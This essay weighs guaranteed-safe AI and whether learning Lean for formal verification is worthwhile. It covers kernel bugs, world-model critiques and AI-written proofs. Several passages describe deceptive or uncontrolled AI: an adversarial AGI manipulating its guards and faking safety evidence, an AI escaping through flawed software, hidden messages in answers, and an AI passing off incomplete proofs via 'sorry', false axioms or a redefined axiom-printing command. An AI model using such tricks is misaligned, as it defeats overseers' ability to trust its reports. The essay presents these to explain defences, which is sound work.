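# Should you learn Lean and formal verification for guaranteed-safe AI research?

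## What is guaranteed-safe AI research, and where does Lean come in?

Guaranteed-safe AI research is a branch of AI safety that seeks mathematical proof that an AI system, or the software around it, stays within stated limits. Its main tool is formal verification, which means proving that a program, a circuit or a model of a system meets a precise written requirement. Most other work on AI safety is experimental. Researchers train models, probe them for bad behaviour and look inside them for the causes. Newcomers who want to work on guarantees are sometimes advised to learn Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that mathematicians use and software engineers have begun to take up. Learning Lean takes months that could be spent on machine learning experiments, and whether that is a good trade depends on what Lean can prove about which systems.

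Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the results. Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion inputs, and fails on exactly one of them. A thousand random tests have roughly a one in four million chance of finding that input. Such testing may be good enough against accidents, since the bad input will seldom come up in ordinary use either, but it is poor protection against an attacker who searches for that input. A proof covers all 4.3 billion inputs at once by reasoning from the program's code.

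### A capped dose, line by line

Here is a complete example in Lean, a function that caps a drug dose and a proof that the cap holds:

```lean
def cap (x : Nat) : Nat := min x 10

theorem cap_le_ten (x : Nat) : cap x ≤ 10 :=
  Nat.min_le_right x 10
```

The first line defines the function, which takes a natural number `x` (`Nat`, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns a natural number. The code after `:=` returns the smaller of `x` and 10. If the numbers are milligrams, a request for 7 mg returns 7 mg, and a request for 500 mg returns 10 mg.

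The next line names the theorem and gives its statement, that `cap x` is at most 10. Because `x` has no particular value, the statement covers every possible request.

The last line is the proof. It uses `Nat.min_le_right`, a theorem in Lean's library that for any natural numbers a and b, the smaller is at most b. Substituting `x` for a and 10 for b gives `min x 10 ≤ 10`. Lean replaces `cap x` in the claim with its definition, checks that the result matches this inequality, and accepts the proof. If the programmer had typed `max` instead of `min` in the definition, the two would not match and Lean would reject the file.

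The theorem doesn't guarantee that the patient gets the right dose. A function that always returns 0 also satisfies it, but the patient would get no drug. Also requiring `cap x` to equal `x` whenever `x` is at most 10 rules out that function, but still permits one that returns 0 for a request of 12. Whether a pump should give 10 milligrams or nothing when a nurse types 12 is a medical question, and someone has to answer it before the correct response can be specified and proved.

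Mathematicians make the same mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles as a statement. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 solves the equation. No proof of a false statement would compile, so the mistake would be discovered. But a proof can compile when a requirement is true but too weak, like the one on the dose, so checking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

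The theorem doesn't cover the pump's motor, its tubing, or whether the device reads "10" as milligrams or millilitres. It also doesn't limit the total dose, so ten requests in ten minutes can still deliver 100 milligrams. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that relying on a theorem about a Lean program requires trusting only the proof checker, but applying that theorem to the compiled program's behaviour requires trusting the compiler too.

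### Why only the kernel needs trust

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI write proofs that a machine checks step by step. The dose example spells out every step, but most Lean users call tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof, or ask an AI. The result must still be a fully explicit proof, which a small part of Lean called the kernel checks against the rules of the logic. A buggy tactic or an unreliable AI can therefore waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is faulty. This makes Lean attractive for safety work, where an untrusted AI may have written the proof.

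The kernel is still a program, and in July 2026 a bug in it led Lean to accept an invalid proof. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. An independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug that was already fixed in its latest version. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

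*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) takes a harsh view of the episode. Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura argues that the trick needed a different bug in each of two programs, so a second checker still helps if users keep it up to date. De Moura seems right about this case, since the current nanoda would have rejected the file, but Paulson's remark about the track record still holds.

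Since October 2026, Lean has come with a checker called con-leche. Its correctness proof shows that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that the set theory behind the proof is. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it, according to *Riemann con leche* by Breitner (2026), who supervised Claude's work on the checker. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

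The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter routine for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes a file with the theorem statements and leaves the proofs blank. The other party, human or AI, fills them in. A tool called comparator then confirms that the statements are unchanged, that several kernels accept the proofs, and that the proofs use no unapproved assumptions. The manual still lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks, since a kernel can't check whether the statement is the one people needed to prove.

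### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (2023), a self-described manifesto by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the longtime AI researcher Steve Omohundro, makes the most ambitious argument for resting AI safety on such proofs. Their imagined opponent is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, that is either malicious itself or in malicious hands. Such a system might find flaws that no tester thought of, manipulate the people guarding it and fake evidence that it is safe, but it could not prove a false theorem. People could use its proofs without trusting it, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, another proof language, that takes about 300 lines of Python.

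They also argue from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way. In their view, evaluations can't replace proof, because a test can reveal a problem but can't show that there is none. The argument depends on a formal description of the system, and much of the criticism concerns how good such descriptions can be.

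They want to see "proof-carrying code" deployed, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification (the precise statement of what a system must or must not do). Hardware would run only this kind of software. A graphics chip would check the proof before running an AI program, and a DNA synthesiser would check it before making a sequence. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them spot omissions, and machines would write the code and the proofs.

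Systems of this kind would use neural networks for learning, then generally discard them before deployment, since Tegmark and Omohundro consider their inner workings too messy to verify easily. A network learns well because tiny changes to its internal numbers, or weights, change its error smoothly, so training can improve it little by little. A search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way, because small changes to a program don't change its error smoothly. After training, the network no longer has this advantage, and ordinary code that captured the same algorithm could run just as fast.

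Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get that code. A language model could write it directly, but a system able to turn all its own black-box knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, which could be too late. Alternatively, another AI with full access to the trained network could work out what the network has learned and rewrite it as a program. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

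In *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk, Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced Python code for the algorithm it had learned. They then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from its training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition is an easy case because it has a short algorithm and an undisputed specification, while a chatbot has neither. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows as networks become more intelligent. If so, the method would become easier to apply to more intelligent networks, where it matters most.

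The manifesto ends with thirteen challenge problems, and someone who knew only Lean could start on fewer than half of them. A few are closely related to Lean: automating formal verification, building a large database of programs with specifications and proofs, and verifying probabilistic programs. Two concern interpretability, and one of these is to build a collection of networks trained on known algorithms, such as sorting, so that researchers can test whether their tools recover the algorithm from the network alone. Many of the rest are about physical devices or institutions, such as sensors that an attacker cannot fool, chips that detect tampering, and governance rules that hold up against clever adversaries. The suggested applications include AI that runs only in permitted places, and graphics chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps supplying them with digital tokens.

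### World model, specification, verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro among them, gave the field its name and a more general framework, around which ARIA, a British research funding agency, has built a £59m programme. A guaranteed-safe system in their sense has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. The guarantee has this form:

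P(harm | world model) ≤ ε

If the world behaves as the model describes, the probability of harm, meaning a breach of the specification, is below a stated bound, ε.

Dalrymple and his co-authors rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the lowest level is to have none, which leaves assumptions about the world hidden in the training data. The scale then rises through black-box simulators, causal models audited by human experts, and models proven faithful to the laws of physics. The highest level also uses no world model, because it requires the system to be safe in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything people want in every situation, which nobody expects soon. Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee, through test suites and statistical estimates of risk, to formal proof of the bound.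 The framework therefore allows for a good deal of work that involves no proof assistant.

The dose example shows how the parts fit together. Let the specification be that no single dose in a course of 1,000 exceeds 11 milligrams. Let the world model be that the pump delivers at most 10% more than the software commands, except when it develops a fault, which happens with a probability of at most one in a million per dose. The theorem about `cap` guarantees that the software never commands more than 10 milligrams, so a dose above 11 requires a fault. Over 1,000 doses the chance of at least one fault is at most 1,000 times one in a million. The guarantee is then:

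P(some dose exceeds 11 mg | world model) ≤ 0.001

Lean could check every step of that reasoning, but the figure of one in a million would have to come from engineers running pumps on a bench. If they got it wrong, the proof would remain valid while the patients were in more danger than it implied. The specification also still does not limit the total dose. Fixing that would require a pharmacological model of how fast the body clears the drug.

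### Three things one might prove something about

Proposals for guaranteed safety differ in whether the proof covers the neural network itself, its proposed actions, or the ordinary software and hardware around it.

Lean is currently least useful for verifying the network itself. A large model has billions of weights, and for most of the behaviour that worries people, nobody has a precise specification to prove. Researchers who verify trained networks mostly use specialised tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which take a network and a range of inputs and compute limits on the outputs. For instance, they can show whether any small change to an image could alter the label a network gives it. Lean has some tooling in this area too. TorchLean, a bridge to the machine learning library PyTorch, came out in May 2026, according to Lean's own timeline. But a Lean proof in a machine learning paper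 is often about the mathematics of a training method rather than a particular trained network. For example, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) used Lean to check all five of its theoretical results, with some standard results missing from Lean's library assumed as axioms.

Proofs about actions treat the network as a black box and check each action it proposes, as `cap` does with a requested dose. Lean suits this when the rule is exact and the world model can be written as definitions. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), language-model agents explore an environment and build a model of it in Lean, where the kernel can check proofs about it. To find how likely a bad outcome is, engineers more often use probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM, which calculate the chance that a system ever reaches a forbidden state. For machines that move continuously, such as drones, they use tools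 that compute every position the machine could reach. Lean can still check the mathematics behind such tools, but engineers seldom start with Lean.

Lean is well suited to ordinary software, because programs are already precise objects and many have precise requirements. Microsoft uses Lean on SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a published standard into a formal specification, translate the working code, written in Rust, into a model, and prove that the model meets the specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar method for cryptographic code in an Ethereum Foundation project, where AI systems find the proofs and Lean's kernel checks them. None of this code is an AI system, but it matters to AI safety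 because an AI trying to escape, or a thief trying to steal one, has to get through software like this.

Chip designers have relied for decades on automatic solvers that check circuits with little human guidance, and Lean is not the usual choice for verifying hardware. Lean is even harder to apply to physical attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices whose sensors detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys inside, together with a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Before anyone could write that proof in Lean, someone would have to work out which attacks are physically possible.

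## Can mathematical proof make AI systems safe?

Some of the sharpest criticism of guaranteed-safe AI comes from people who like formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use. It generates random inputs in search of one that breaks a property the developer has stated, such as "the dose never exceeds 10". In his October 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, speaking for himself and not for his employer, said that formal verification belongs in the portfolio of AI safety research but that its advocates claim too much for it. He objects that AI models are too large to reason about, that a world model only moves the problem, and that verified tools can't replace work on making general AI safe. He had also declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse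 and colleagues that named the field.

### Models with billions of weights

Even a small language model has a few billion weights, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The tools bound a network's output for a given range of inputs by computing the range of values each layer could produce, one layer at a time.

However, the ranges grow too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results. The true sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that tracks only the ranges gives −4 to 4. Better tools, such as α,β-CROWN, track how each quantity depends on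 the original inputs. When the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem into cases and try again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

An annual competition gives a fair picture of how far these tools have come. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Tools had to determine whether altering anywhere from one to all of its 150,528 input values could change the label. VGG-16 was also among the benchmarks a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Other problems in 2026 concerned much smaller networks, covering the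 advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance network and the stability of a drone's controller.

Proofs of this kind often cover only some of the test inputs, even for networks built to make verification easier. One classifier in the 2026 competition provably gives the right label to 66% of 10,000 small test images when each pixel value can change by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figure is 35%. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are even harder to verify. The two in the competition's transformer benchmark have only about 70,000 weights each, because their layers and attention heads were cut down to make verification feasible.

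Network size alone is somewhat less of a barrier than it was. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed output bounds for a network with about a billion weights, and halved the memory needed per graphics processor by splitting the work between two. But this was an artificial network with a single hidden layer. On a six-layer network, the same method gave bounds hundreds of units looser than those computed on one processor. Another of their methods gave bounds identical to the single-processor ones but saved less memory.

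Language models also have too many possible inputs to check one by one. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, test every text up to a given length to be certain about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

Researchers can still get much weaker guarantees about large language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to one prompt passes a chosen check. Its tool explores the most probable replies first and adds up their probabilities. If passing replies account for 70% of the probability and failing replies for 5%, with 25% unexplored, the chance of passing is between 70% and 95%. The tool works on models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and it certified up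 to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a sampling-based method did. The bound holds only for that prompt and depends on the check, which can be as crude as a search for a piece of text.

Hatfield-Dodds's second complaint about weights is that many verifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. He says that conclusions that ignore this are "completely irrelevant".

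That overstates the rounding problem for small networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the cases they describe lie extremely close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property. PyRAT, a leading verification tool, already accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. Omohundro proposes widening every range enough to contain any possible rounding error. In a very large network, though, the ranges could easily become too wide to prove anything, so rounding makes large networks even harder to verify.

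The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof that a separate program can check, which would make these tools work more like Lean.

Omohundro agrees that proofs about the inner workings of transformers are unlikely to be practical. He and Tegmark want a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that allows an action only if the AI supplies a proof that the action is safe. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a less demanding arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). For example, a neural network might fly a drone, with a simple autopilot in reserve that can only hover and land. Before each move, a checker works out whether the autopilot could still land the drone safely afterwards, and if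 not, the autopilot takes over. Engineers need proofs about the autopilot and the checker, covering only a few moves ahead, but none about the network.

I think this reply succeeds for systems like the drone. Although the model is too large for us to prove that it will behave well, we may still be able to prove things about which actions the checker allows. The checker still needs a model of the world to predict what each action would do.

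### When the world model is wrong

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework of world model, specification and verifier only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather put that effort directly into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Call a model adequate if the real system does only what the model allows. Then:

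P(harm) ≤ P(harm | adequate model) + P(inadequate model)

A proof limits the risk only if the model it relies on is adequate; otherwise it offers no protection, and in the worst case harm is certain. Suppose engineers prove that the risk is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they used a wrong model. The total bound is then about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change that total, while halving the chance of a wrong model would roughly halve it. The 1% estimate has to come from testing and expert judgement, evidence that advocates of proof consider inadequate on its own.

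The true risk may be much lower than the bound, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. A pump might deliver 12% too much without hurting anyone. But an attacker will search for the places where the model is wrong, so the worst case is a more realistic guide against a capable attacker.

Andrew Dickson made the same kind of argument about physical systems in a 2024 essay. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. This assured them that certain internal bugs would not make the program fail, but it did not guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not break. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to Mars missions to software. He also argues that a model detailed enough to predict physical harm would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make.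 Even with a proof about a machine's design, the owner would not know whether the actual machine matched that design.

Dickson says that advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the 2024 paper, whose goal is a quantified bound on the risk. Ammann adds that a model can be vague as long as it is right. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, the earlier drug pump model put a limit on the excess dose without predicting the dose. Such a model doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions. To check that a machine matches its proof, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but accepts that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

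Omohundro uses bridges as an example. Engineers have tested design rules and know when they apply, and bridges built to those rules seldom fall. Lean could check that a new design follows them. Another commenter objects that the rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, so an AI that wanted it to collapse could look for a design that met every rule and still fell down. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practices are not robust against powerful adversaries, so he wants stronger formal models, most of which don't exist yet.

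Ammann also proposes monitors that compare a running system with its model and switch to a safer mode when the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea, but says it would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. The calculation suggests a monitor would still be useful, because the proof reduces the first term and the monitor reduces the harm from the second. If a monitor caught nine out of ten mismatches in time, and the safer mode always worked, the bound would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%. The monitor has to react before the harm happens. That may be possible with a power grid, but a monitor is little use once someone has released a virus.

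Progress on physical systems has been slow. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would make a provably unpickable mechanical lock by the end of 2026. Such a lock was on a list of demonstration projects that Omohundro helped draw up, and a lock is much simpler than most of what the field hopes to make safe. A co-author of the 2024 paper took the bet, but later put the chance of winning below 10% because no relevant physical project had started.

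### The argument over DNA synthesis

Hatfield-Dodds's main example of an impossible world model is DNA synthesis. In his account, Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what all of the DNA in humans does. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of an entire human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

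The 2023 manifesto has a narrower example, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has since said that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and a machine that makes nothing else. Such a machine needs a program that compares each sequence with the list and hardware that nobody can manipulate into skipping the comparison, but it doesn't need a model of the human body. Formally verifying the program is well within reach, but building the hardware is much harder.

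The criticism fits the 2024 paper better. Dickson quotes its proposal to prove that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Such a proof requires a model of what the sequence might do.

Omohundro's version leaves the biology to the board, so the proof would show only that the machine obeys the board's list, not that the list is adequate. A list of permitted sequences would block a lot of legitimate research, which often needs DNA that nobody has made before. If the board listed forbidden pathogens instead, new ones would get through. And unless the board considered how sequences combine, a buyer could order several permitted fragments and join them into something dangerous.

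Ammann suggests modelling one part of the biology: whether a virus can get into human cells, which it must do to infect someone. A checker could compare every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. This means simulating a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres instead of a whole body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but that kind of error is acceptable. Ammann concedes that current technology can't do this. The test also covers only one route to harm, and would miss, for instance, a gene that makes a harmless bacterium produce a toxin.

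People are another part of the world that is hard to model. Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious but correct model of it. As a partial workaround, Ammann's post suggests asking the AI only for things with a single correct answer. An AI asked for the smallest prime factor of a number can give the answer or decline, so it has almost no room to hide a message. Where several answers are acceptable, engineers could limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would fit these restrictions. Essays, business plans and conversations would not, and they are among the main things people use AI for.

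So the objection about world models still holds for anything that depends on human minds or poorly understood biology. It is weaker for machines whose limits engineers know well, and weakest for software.

### Verified tools and the AI that remains

Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but he objects when people offer this as an alternative to building general AI. He thinks ordinary code will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers will keep using machine learning and someone will have to deal with the risks. The gatekeeper has a similar problem, because if every potentially dangerous action needed a proof, a company that skipped the proofs could move much faster.

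He also thinks that AI that only answers questions will not stay that way for long. A user can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, then run the commands, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code can automate this loop, which turns the tool into an agent.

Omohundro replies that he wants to protect the things an AI might attack, not to get rid of machine learning. This answers the point about loops rather well, because if a server's login code has no flaws, an agent will find it as hard to break into as a tool or a human thief would. The protection also doesn't depend on whether the AI's developer was careful. Ammann points to seL4, a verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), and to HACMS, a US military research programme on software that resists hacking. Ammann thinks verified software could end the cycle of attackers finding flaws and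 defenders patching them. ARIA's programme has since moved towards cybersecurity as well.

Ammann's claim that HACMS showed formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs is too strong, because a proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps what the program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip over and over until bits flip in the rows next to them. An attacker can use this to break in even if the software matches its specification. This is the world-model problem again, although a memory chip is far easier to study than a human body, and engineers can add the attack to the model once they know about it.

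Verified infrastructure also offers little protection against an AI that already has permission to act. An assistant with access to its user's email can send a persuasive lie through a bug-free mail server. Hatfield-Dodds has said that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", though he later added that it could be part of one. I think it matters slightly more than that, because a developer's safeguards no longer matter if thieves can copy the model, and preventing theft is partly a software security problem. But his main point stands, since someone still has to find out whether the AI itself can be trusted.

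### Two different claims

In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. He noted that the two arguments often come from different people. Considering the two claims separately makes much of the dispute clearer.

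All of the objections apply to the strong claim that people can prove a general AI system safe. The weights are too large to verify, nobody has an adequate model of the people and institutions the AI would affect, and safe tools would not make the AI itself safe. Ammann doesn't defend this claim. She says the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and a better fit for power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid.

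The modest claim is that people can prove that particular components resist particular attacks. This holds however large neural networks are, because the component can be ordinary code. The objection about world models partly applies, as Rowhammer shows, but engineers can test assumptions about a chip or a compiler much more thoroughly than assumptions about society. Verified components don't replace other safety work, but this is an objection only to people who claim they do.

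## What has changed now that AI can write proofs?

Formal verification used to take too much work to consider for most software. The usual example is seL4, a verified microkernel. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) puts the work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years, which also includes design, programming and much new research. The group proved 7,500 lines of C correct, leaving out the assembly and boot code. These figures work out to roughly 300 to 344 lines per person-year. The proof was written by hand and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages.

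AI now writes ordinary code far faster than that. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The job would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying 16,000 lines would take more than 46 person-years. Unless proofs become faster to write too, people will verify a shrinking share of the software they run.

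### Vericoding in 2025

Vericoding means having AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested how well AI could do this. A typical task defines binary numbers as lists of 0s and 1s and asks for a function that adds two of them, with a proof that the result is a valid binary number with the right value. The AI model writes the missing code and proof, a script looks for cheating, and the proof checker runs. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with five attempts on most tasks.

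The benchmark was the largest of its kind, with 12,504 specifications. Nine off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust code) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model in each language solved about 68%, 31% and 18%.

These rates aren't a clean comparison of the languages, so they don't show that a newcomer should learn Dafny. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the model has to choose the steps. A person writing Lean can see what remains to be proved after every step, but these models got this information only five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's rate was low mainly because the models had trained on little Lean software, though on a lot of Lean mathematics.

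The tasks also differed between languages. The team used AI to translate many specifications between languages, which weakened some of them, especially in Verus. About a quarter of the Lean tasks came from one source and relied on a new Lean feature, and the models solved only 7.6% of them. Without that source, Lean's rate would be about 33% and Verus's about 40%, which would close most of the gap. Lean's 27% also excludes 4,006 tasks with looser specifications, which the team reported separately. The models solved 42% of those. Dafny's lead is more solid because it came first on all eight sources of tasks.

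These results are now out of date. They came from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models of that generation, and progress was already fast. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program is already written and the AI only has to supply the proof hints, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025.

The tasks were also small, typically solvable in under 100 lines, and the models failed more often as their solutions grew longer. Researchers have since begun testing AI on proofs inside existing code, which is closer to a verification engineer's daily work. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs that depend on the rest of a code repository.

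### A compression library and the Riemann hypothesis

The best example from 2026 is zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer. Ammann reports that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, ported zlib to Lean using a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

Few real programs have a specification like this one, which fits on one line, is undisputed, and covers every possible input file. Even so, a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, and so would one that took a week per file. It also covers decompression only for files that the library itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. Each of these gaps needs its own theorem. The proof also applies only to the Lean port, so computers that run the original C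 version gain nothing until someone replaces it with the port.

AI has gone further in mathematics. Ammann notes that in 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs in Lean. A year later, according to Bursuc and colleagues, the AI systems Seed-Prover and Seed-Geometry together solved five of the contest's six problems. By November 2026, mathematicians were using con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

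This success carries over to software in one respect. Once someone has written a precise statement, finding the proof is the same kind of search in both fields, and the same kernel rejects mistakes. Software even has an advantage, because an AI that can't prove its program correct can rewrite the program until the proof is easy, as the vericoding models could. In mathematics, it can't change the theorem it was asked to prove.

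With software, the hard part is stating precisely what to prove. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, even though nobody has proved it. Nobody has such a precise statement of what a web browser should do, and its behaviour depends on hardware, timing and other programs running alongside it. Browsers also change all the time, and each change can break a proof that took months to write. Codebases that people maintain and attack are among the things that Ammann says verification has not yet reached at scale. Results in pure mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI can find hard proofs, but weak evidence that anyone will soon verify a browser.

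### What a person still has to check

Suppose an AI returns a Lean file and reports that it has finished the proof. The first thing to look for is a gap. This theorem is about the dose-capping function from the start of the report:

```lean
theorem cap_pos (x : Nat) : 0 < cap x := by
  sorry
```

The claim that the capped dose is always above zero is false for a request of 0, but the placeholder `sorry` makes Lean accept it for now. Lean prints a warning, but in a large project the `sorry` may be in a minor result several files away from the main theorem. The command `#print axioms cap_pos` lists the axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof) that the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Here the list includes `sorryAx`, which shows that the proof is incomplete.

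An AI can also get the same false theorem without using `sorry`:

```lean
axiom no_zero (x : Nat) : 0 < x

theorem cap_pos (x : Nat) : 0 < cap x := no_zero (cap x)
```

This time Lean gives no warning. The first line declares that every natural number is above zero, which is false, and a false axiom like this one can be used to prove anything. `#print axioms` would list `no_zero`. Most ordinary Lean proofs depend on some of three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are no cause for concern. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation, though some are defensible. For example, a tactic called `native_decide` speeds up big calculations by running compiled code, but it adds an axiom that requires the reader to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

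An AI could cheat by redefining the command to print a clean list of axioms. The stricter routine with the comparator tool is safer for untrusted proofs because it checks the axioms from outside the file.

Neither method catches a bad condition in the theorem itself. For example, a theorem about natural numbers that begins "if x is less than 0, then" is true whatever comes next, because no natural number is less than 0, and its proof needs no suspicious axioms. Someone has to read the statement and notice that it never applies. It helps to try the theorem on a few concrete cases, including one that should fail.

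Faulty specifications are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. In roughly 9% the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation of the original. So in about a quarter of these successes, the AI had correctly proved something other than what the task's designers intended. For one set of tasks, adding plain-English descriptions to the formal specifications did not significantly improve the models' success rate. The descriptions may be more useful to human reviewers, who can compare them with the specifications.

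The last check takes place outside Lean. Engineers have to test the proof's assumptions about the memory, compiler or pump on the real machine, and confirm that the code they install is the code the proof covers. A regulator or customer who had no part in the verification has even more reason to ask for evidence of this.

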